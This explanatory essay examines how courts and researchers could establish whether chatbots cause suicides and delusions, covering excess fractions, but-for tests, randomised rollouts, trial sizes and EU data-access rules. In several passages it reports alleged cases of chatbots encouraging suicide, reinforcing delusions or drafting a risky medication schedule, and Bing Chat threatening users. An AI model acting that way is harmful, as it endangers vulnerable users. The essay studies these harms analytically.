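Much of the blame that AI companies face starts with a single person's case. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight American states and five private plaintiffs brought against the company that October. The number of suits is weak evidence of causation. The eight states, for instance, shared lawyers and filed long identical passages, so their complaints are hardly eight independent findings.

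Whether ChatGPT caused one woman's death is a separate question from whether chatbots raise the death rate, and either answer can be yes when the other is no.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and chatbots have no effect on anyone's risk of suicide. At about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly the world average, some 90,000 users would still die by suicide every year, or nearly 250 a day. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks simply because they used one regularly. Reporters and lawyers could find hundreds of such cases whether or not chatbots are dangerous, so the cases alone cannot show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

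A flat rate cannot show that chatbots are harmless either. If they led to 5,000 deaths in a year and prevented 5,000 others, the total would still be 90,000. A higher rate also would not show whether a chatbot caused a particular death. If chatbots raised the total by 10 per cent, 99,000 users would die, but 90,000 of those deaths would have happened anyway.

A real rise could also be hard to see. The American suicide rate rose by 37 per cent between 2000 and 2018, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. That is an average of about 1.8 per cent a year, before ChatGPT was released. If chatbots now added 1 per cent, or 900 deaths a year in the example, the national figures would look much as they usually do.

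### From a rate to a person

The excess fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure:

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Relative risk (RR) is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The table applies the formula to the 90,000 deaths.

| RR | Deaths with chatbots | Extra deaths | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
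| 1.5 | 135,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 180,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 270,000 | 180,000 | 67% |

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for judges, explains that some courts accept a relative risk above 2 as sufficient evidence, because more than half of the cases among exposed people are then excess cases. Some courts require a relative risk above 2, while others allow a plaintiff to succeed with a lower figure and other evidence.

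The rule works only if the exposure caused the higher risk, which would be hard to show for chatbots. Psychologists think people who feel they are a burden to others are more likely to want to die. If such people confide in a chatbot because they don't want to trouble anyone, its heaviest users will have a high suicide rate even if the chatbot has no effect or helps a little.

The plaintiff also has to resemble the people in the study. Green and colleagues cite an example in which the average relative risk is 1.5, but a tenth of the population has a fivefold risk and everyone else has a 1.1-fold risk. The excess fraction is 80 per cent in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. A court that used the 33 per cent implied by the average risk would have a figure far too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

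### Why a small fraction does not clear the chatbot

Even without confounding, the excess fraction is only a minimum for the probability that the exposure caused a particular case. Dawid and Musio also give a formula for the maximum, which comes to 100 per cent for an outcome as rare as suicide. An RR of 1.1 therefore means only that the probability is between 9 and 100 per cent. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer, accordingly argues that an RR below 2 does not by itself show whether causation is more likely than not. Courts have to weigh the RR with the other evidence in the case.

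Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Causal* that the excess fraction is too low when an exposure harms some people and protects others. In the example where chatbots cause 5,000 deaths and prevent 5,000, RR is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, even though chatbots caused one in every 18 of the deaths that occurred.

The excess fraction also understates the share of cases an exposure caused when the exposure makes cases happen sooner. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years 24 of them develop leukaemia, when doctors would have expected 18 without the radiation, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 per cent. The radiation may have given six men leukaemia and done nothing to the other 18, or it may have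 brought every case forward by five years. In the second case, the six men who fell ill in the last five years would have stayed healthy until the study ended if they had not been exposed. That accounts for the excess, but the radiation harmed all 24. Both explanations fit the same data, and a larger study would not show which is right.

Judges count an exposure as a cause of an event if the event would otherwise have happened later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. If a conversation with a chatbot led someone to die this month instead of two years from now, it would not change a five-year count of deaths. But it would have taken two years of life, during which the person might have found help.

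### Without which chatbot?

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. Dawid and Musio observe that the answer depends on what one assumes would have happened instead. If a woman took 80 milligrams of a drug, the answer may differ depending on whether she would otherwise have taken 40 milligrams or none.

In the chatbot cases, the comparison is often with a safer chatbot. The suit described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* alleges that the chatbot's design led to a woman's death. To assess that claim, a court would have to ask what she would have done if the same chatbot had answered differently. A study comparing users with non-users could not answer that question, because a careless design could have led to this woman's death even if chatbots save lives on average.

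The but-for test also gives an odd result when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her stone breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Similarly, a desperate person encouraged by a chatbot might have found the same encouragement on a web forum that night. The chatbot would then fail the but-for test, although most people would say that it had contributed.

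### What a transcript adds

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a dated transcript, while a lung tumour carries no record of how it began. Unlike a death rate, the transcript can show whether the user was already planning suicide, whether the chatbot argued for or against it, and how the user's own words changed over the following weeks.

Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers" in the presence of man. His father believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The shared vocabulary is good evidence that the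 conversations and the boy's thinking were connected, but weaker evidence about which influenced the other, and it cannot show whether Mathias would have lived without those conversations.

In principle, a court could combine a transcript with statistics. An RR of 1.1 gives odds of at least 1 to 10 that the chatbot made the difference. Suppose the transcript contains a kind of exchange that is ten times as common in cases where a chatbot made the difference as in other cases. That would raise odds of 1 to 10 to even odds, a probability of 50 per cent. But the factor of ten is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. A passage that looks damning after a death may also occur in thousands of conversations whose users came to no harm. Families and their lawyers see only the transcripts from their own cases, while the company holds the rest.

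Chat transcripts also leave out most of a person's life, so a jury may blame the chatbot too much, just as people who followed Iran's protests online gave Twitter too much credit.

### What the companies reply

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

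A helpline recommendation from the chatbot and a user's earlier risk are both relevant, but neither is decisive. A chatbot that recommends a helpline one day can deepen the user's despair on another. An earlier risk is a reason to think that the death might have happened anyway, but it may also have made the user more vulnerable to what the chatbot wrote. Green and colleagues give lung cancer as an example of two causes acting together. Smoking multiplies the risk by about 10, asbestos by about 5, and both together by at least 50. Among people exposed to both, removing the smoking would prevent 90 per cent of the cases (by reducing the multiple from 50 to 5), and removing the asbestos would prevent 80 per cent (from 50 to 10). The two shares add up to 170 per cent because most of the cases needed both causes.

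The same reasoning applies to the suit reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, in which a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness could have caused delusions on its own, but that doesn't rule out the chatbot having contributed to what happened.

Causation may be easier to establish when the alleged mechanism is physical. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Doctors know that reducing these drugs can cause seizures. According to Green and colleagues, courts may not require population studies when they understand the mechanism well. Her parents would still have to show that she followed the schedule, and that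 she would not have reduced the medicine in much the same way without it.

With a crime, another person's decision comes between the chatbot and the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. These arguments are mainly about OpenAI's duty to strangers. If they succeed, the case could end without anyone deciding whether the gunman would have acted without ChatGPT.

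Settlements also leave open whether an AI system caused a death. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing.

### Delusions and the wider population

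Delusions can go away, so doctors can sometimes see what happens when a patient stops using a chatbot and starts again. In a 2025 case report, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The transcripts showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic drugs, then fell ill again three months later.

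The relapse cannot isolate the chatbots' effect because too much changed at once. She was still using chatbots heavily, but she had also stopped the antipsychotics and restarted a prescribed stimulant. Stimulants can contribute to psychosis, as can lost sleep, and she had been short of sleep before the first episode. The report makes it plausible that a chatbot can worsen a delusion, but it cannot show how often that happens or whether she would have become ill anyway.

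OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million and 700,000 people respectively. In the earlier example, about 1,700 users die by suicide each week. Even if all of them had conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent that week, they would be fewer than one in 800 of the people who did. The estimates show that many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not whether they are safer or less safe afterwards.

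Much of the other research tests the chatbots themselves. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), for example, is about how chatbots respond when someone with suicidal thoughts declines a suggestion to seek professional help. Such tests can reveal a dangerous design, but they do not measure deaths.

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark may have come closest to a population study. They searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, in some cases by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, since staff do not routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, since some of the 38 might have become just as ill without one. The researchers had no comparison group, so they could not calculate the relative risk that a court would need.

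## How can the effects of a deployed AI system be measured without a premature verdict?

The Aarhus researchers had no comparison group because nobody had created one before chatbots spread. An AI company could create one for its next feature, because it decides who gets the feature and when. It has to plan this before the release, since nobody can later record how people were doing without the feature.

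### Before the release

Suppose a company is about to give its chatbot a long-term memory, so that it can draw on everything a user has ever typed. The company hopes this will make people less lonely, while critics fear that vulnerable users will become dependent on it. "Is the memory harmful?" is too vague to test, so before the release the company should publish four choices:

- the outcome, such as psychiatric hospital admissions
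- the comparison, such as the same chatbot without the memory (not life without a chatbot)
- the time horizon, such as one year, with a second look after three
- the smallest effect that matters, such as a 10 per cent rise in admissions

Publishing these choices makes it harder to pick a convenient outcome later. If researchers check 20 unrelated outcomes that the memory does not affect, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. Many journals now publish field experiments only if researchers registered a plan in advance, but Wilder and Zhou point out that machine learning conferences do not require this.

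They also want researchers to justify the outcomes they measure, because it is tempting to use whatever a digital platform already records. Projects that send people health messages, for example, sometimes measure whether people engage with the messages because that is easier than finding out whether they become healthier. Hours of use would be a poor measure of the effects of the chatbot's memory, since someone who talks to it all night might be less lonely or more dependent.

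The company should also record the outcome, and who its users are, for at least a year before the release. Otherwise it could blame the release for a later rise in admissions that was part of an older trend or came from a change in the mix of users, for instance if the memory attracts people who are already ill.

A small pilot can find faults, but Wilder and Zhou warn that it is usually unsuitable for judging effects. Goyal and colleagues discuss simulation software in which AI-generated characters play the members of an online community, so that its managers can test a rule before imposing it. In their invented example, 30 per cent of discussions turn into severe harassment without an automated peacemaker, and 8 per cent do with one. The software can run the same discussion twice, which is impossible with real people, but the result applies to real people only if the characters react as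 real people would.

### At the release

The simplest fair method is a lottery for early access. If a company gives its chatbot's memory feature to a random half of its users in January and to the rest in July, everyone gets it, and the first six months work as a randomised trial. To measure slower effects, the company needs a holdout, a randomly chosen comparison group that does not receive the feature. With a billion users, a 2 per cent holdout would be 20 million people. Some of them may switch to a rival chatbot that has a memory, which would make the measured effect too small.

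Randomising which individuals get an AI system gives a misleading measure of its overall effect when one person's gain is another's loss. For example, if an AI tool improves job applications in towns where the number of vacancies is fixed, the people who get it may be hired in place of those who don't.

| Jobseekers in the town who have the tool | Users who find work within a month | Non-users who find work | All jobseekers |
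|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 20% |
| Half | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| All | 20% | – | 20% |

In a trial inside the second town, the tool would appear to raise a jobseeker's chances of finding work by 8 percentage points, but its effect on the town as a whole is zero because users take jobs that non-users would have got. Researchers can detect this only by randomly choosing which towns get the tool. If they also vary the share of people who get it in each town, they can measure the spillover, here the 4 points that non-users lose.

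According to Wilder and Zhou, a similar problem arises when an algorithm decides who gets a scarce service. If a hospital's system chooses which patients a nurse will telephone, calling one patient means not calling another, so the fair comparison is between hospitals.

Randomising groups takes many more people, because pupils at the same school or residents of the same town resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

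1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. For schools of 500 pupils and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is 11.

### How many people a trial needs

Some of the outcomes that people worry about most are rare. Suppose one affects 10 people per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world suicide rate, and a company wants to be able to detect a 10 per cent rise. The number of people it needs in each group is

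n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the yearly risk without the feature (0.00010) and p₂ is the risk with it (0.00011). The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent level for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of reaching that level if the rise is real. The answer is about 16.5 million people in each group, whom the researchers would have to follow for a year.

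The trial has to be so big because cases are rare. Groups of 16.5 million would have about 1,650 cases without the feature and 1,815 with it, a difference of 165. The standard error of that difference is about 59 (the square root of 1,650 + 1,815), so a difference of 165 is unlikely to be due to chance. In groups a hundredth of the size, the expected numbers would be about 16 and 18, which are too close to distinguish from chance variation.

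| Rise in the outcome | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 billion |
| 10% | 16.5 million |
| 50% | 785,000 |
| 100% | 235,000 |

These figures assume that everyone who is offered the feature uses it. If only half do, a 10 per cent rise among users becomes a 5 per cent rise in the whole group, and each group needs about 64 million people.

Only the largest providers have enough users for a trial of this kind, and even they have only the conversations, while health services hold the hospital and death records. Someone would have to link the two without exposing people's private lives.

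Trials of more common outcomes can be much smaller. If 10 per cent of users develop symptoms of depression in a year, about 14,700 people per group are enough to detect a rise to 11 per cent. Starting with common outcomes is sensible, though a feature that has no effect on ordinary depression could still endanger a few people in crisis.

### After the release

Researchers should run placebo tests on outcomes the feature cannot have affected, as the study of VK did. If people whose chatbot has memory get appendicitis more often than people whose chatbot doesn't, or were already entering hospital more often in the year before they got the feature, a difference in psychiatric admissions may have nothing to do with the memory.

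Researchers should also state which version of the model they measured. A company may replace its model several times during a trial, and an average across versions can hide the differences between them. If one version raises admissions by 10 per cent for six months and the next lowers them by 10 per cent for six months, the average for the year shows no effect, although the first version did harm and the current one does good. Even a correct result can be out of date within a year, as METR's finding about programmers was.

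Evaluators also need to fix the dates of their analyses in advance. A team that checks its data five times at equal intervals, and announces an effect as soon as one check is significant, has about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm, compared with 5 per cent for a single check. Statisticians can correct for this if they know the number of checks in advance. Scheduling an analysis three years ahead also makes it harder for a company to stop after an early reassuring result and never look for slower effects.

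### If nobody held a lottery

Often researchers can only compare people who chose to use an AI system with people who did not. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a measure of how easily a hidden confounder could explain such a comparison away. They call it the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the relative risk. Suppose heavy users of a chatbot are 1.2 times as likely as other people to enter a psychiatric hospital, after the researchers have adjusted for everything they could measure. The E-value is 1.2 + √0.24, or 1.69. Loneliness could therefore account for the whole difference if it were 1.69 times as common among heavy users and made admission 1.69 times as likely. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher. Confounders of that strength are easy to imagine, so an RR of 1.2 is weak evidence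 that the chatbot does harm.

A confounder that is strong enough to explain a result may still fail to do so. Suppose loneliness is 1.5 times as common among heavy users as among other people, and doubles the risk of admission. VanderWeele and Ding's formula, on which the E-value is based, gives the worst-case bias by dividing the product of these two figures by their sum minus one. The result is 3 ÷ 2.5, or 1.2, which means loneliness could raise the heavy users' relative risk by up to 20 per cent. But if 30 per cent of heavy users and 20 per cent of other people are lonely, it raises that risk by only about 8 per cent (1.30 ÷ 1.20), because most people in both groups are not lonely.

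VanderWeele and Ding illustrate the E-value with studies of breastfeeding. In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The E-value is 7.26, or 3.0 at the lower end of the uncertainty range, so a confounder would have to be strong to explain the result. Another study found that breastfed children had 0.80 times the usual risk of leukaemia. For a protective effect the formula uses the inverse, 1.25, which gives an E-value of only 1.8, or 1.4 at the end of the range closest to no effect. Yet the leukaemia result was highly significant, with a p-value below 0.001. A huge sample can make it almost certain that an association exists without making it any more likely to be causal, and the same is true when an AI company reports a pattern among a hundred million users.

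The E-value does not account for missing data, poor measurement or bias in who took part. It also depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for. An E-value of 1.69 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for income, illness and loneliness than in one that adjusted only for age.

A low E-value does not show that a technology is harmless either. If a study finds that users and non-users have the same risk, a confounder associated with both use and the outcome by risk ratios of 1.69 each could be masking a true risk ratio of 1.2, perhaps because the users were healthier to begin with.

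### What "no effect found" rules out

Researchers who find no effect should report which effects they can rule out. If the large trial found 1,650 cases in each group, the uncertainty range would run from about 7 per cent fewer cases to 7 per cent more. They could fairly report that the feature probably does not raise the risk by more than 7 per cent. They should also say how many people that could affect, because 7 per cent more cases among a billion users would mean 7,000 more a year.

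Suppose a pilot follows 10,000 people for a year and finds no cases. That would happen 37 per cent of the time if the feature were harmless, 14 per cent if it doubled the risk, and 5 per cent if it tripled it. The developer could truthfully announce that nobody had come to harm, but the result would be hardly any evidence that the feature was safe.

A run of successes can be misleading. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. With 95 per cent confidence, nine successes rule out only a failure risk above about 28 per cent per flight. Counting all 24 earlier flights by the shuttle fleet lowers that limit to about 12 per cent, which would still be an alarming risk for a crew.

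### Who can measure the effects now?

AI companies are in the best position to measure the effects of their systems. Technology companies constantly run randomised comparisons, called A/B tests, to choose between versions of a product. But much of what AI companies publish is about how people use their systems. Anthropic's data on the tasks people give Claude and OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning are useful, but neither has a comparison group. Researchers have published trials of AI in ordinary work, such as the ones that gave a coding tool to programmers at Microsoft and Accenture, but those trials measured output and not harm.

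Companies also have reasons not to look for harm or publish what they find. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. They also cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. The lawsuits over deaths and delusions may make companies more careful but could also discourage them from measuring harm.

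Independent researchers have been losing access to social media data. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free academic access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. She asks who will be able to check whether Meta's new protections for American teenagers work. Meta agreed to these in August 2026 to settle lawsuits, subject to court approval, and the British government expects similar ones. If British teenagers get them later than Americans, the delay could be a natural experiment, but only if independent researchers can see data from both countries.

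The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data. Article 40(12) covers data that are already public on a service, and Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors, elections or mental health. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became subject to the Act's strictest rules on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission classed it as a very large online search engine, an awkward fit. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its 159 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience and that many conversations involve no search. It is not yet clear whether the rules also cover these ordinary conversations, which matter most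 for delusions and suicide, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think they may.

Researchers could begin applying for platforms' internal data in October 2025. By the following May, regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, submitted one of the early requests to find out whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to other websites. In September, regulators had still not approved any applications, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. Applicants must meet strict data security standards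 and apply separately for each platform.

Article 40 gives researchers data but does not let them decide who gets a feature. The most valuable data they could obtain may therefore be the results of A/B tests in which companies have already assigned features at random. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for these results.

The EU's AI Act should eventually add information about what goes wrong, but later than planned. According to National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The duties to monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents are in a separate chapter, but they cover the same systems, so they will probably produce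 little information before those dates. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death. A company therefore has to decide whether its system led to the harm before it knows whether it must file a report, and if it wrongly decides that the system didn't, it will report nothing. Incident reports also have no comparison group. They are better for noticing a new kind of problem than for estimating how much harm AI does.

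Conflicts of interest also affect the information regulators receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control of regulators' decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. The European Commission (2025) says researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding to get data under Article 40. These requirements are sensible, but they don't remove every bias, since campaigners and academics can also have a stake in finding harm.

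A good arrangement would have the company supply the data while outsiders choose which outcomes to measure and publish the results whatever they are. The 2020 election studies of Facebook and Instagram came close to this. A contract should also require the company to record every change to its product during the study, which would have prevented much of the argument over Meta's 63 temporary changes.

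### Decisions that cannot wait

A trial that won't produce results for three years is little help to a government that has to decide this year. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is difficult. The effects also become harder to measure as a technology spreads, because a comparison group is harder to find, as METR discovered with programmers.

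The International AI Safety Report, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve so suddenly that governments may have to act before there is much evidence of a risk. Rules made early may prove useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for conclusive evidence may be too late to prevent serious harm.

Some people want evidence of a risk before governments regulate AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that regulation had to be "based on empirical evidence and science". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, 17 researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting highly committal policies. The history of exaggerated alarms supports this view, and a rule against a danger that doesn't exist can deprive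 people of benefits for years.

Casper and colleagues reply that insisting on evidence first can prevent anyone from collecting it, because companies with no duty to look for harm have good reasons not to. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing the ban but is a reason to require the label now. They list 15 process rules for AI, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one.

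The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 17 researchers demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and also wanted a registry, monitoring and incident reports. Casper and colleagues want governments to require these measures, whereas the 17 did not specify what regulators should do to bring them about. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 had business interests that the article did not disclose, and that tobacco and fossil fuel interests once used calls for more research to delay regulation. These objections are reasons to check the 17 researchers' argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

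Casper and colleagues have the better case on process rules, since companies that report voluntarily can choose which facts to reveal. But none of their 15 measures requires a company to release a feature by lottery or keep a holdout group without it, so a company could comply with all of them and still not know what would have happened without its product.

How much evidence a government should wait for depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let C be the benefit lost by restricting a harmless feature, and L the damage done by leaving a harmful one alone. A restriction is worthwhile once the probability of harm is above C ÷ (C + L). Suppose a feature does 20 units of good a year if it is harmless and 100 units of damage a year if it is harmful. The threshold is then 20 ÷ 120, or about 17 per cent, which is far short of proof. If the probability of harm is 25 per cent, a ban is better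 than a full release, and a trial is better than either.

| Policy | Expected cost in the first year | Expected cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 25 | 125 |
| Ban | 15 | 75 |
| Release to a random tenth, then decide | 16 | 16 |

In the first year, the trial does slightly worse than the ban. A tenth of the damage happens if the feature is harmful, and nine-tenths of the benefit is lost if it is harmless. But a full release or a ban leaves no comparison group, so the government may still not know after five years whether the feature is harmful. With the trial, it knows after one.

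The example favors the trial because it assumes that a year is long enough, that the result is clear, and that the damage stops when the company withdraws the feature. A company can switch off a chatbot's memory, but it can never recall every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that allow anyone to run the model) once it has published them. The case for demanding evidence beforehand is much stronger when nobody can undo the release.

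Governments can test their own rules in the same way. If Australia had started its social media ban for under-16s in a few randomly chosen states and given the law an expiry date, researchers could have compared teenagers' mental health between states before parliament decided whether to renew the law. The EU plans regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, but member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set them up, according to the law firm VdA.
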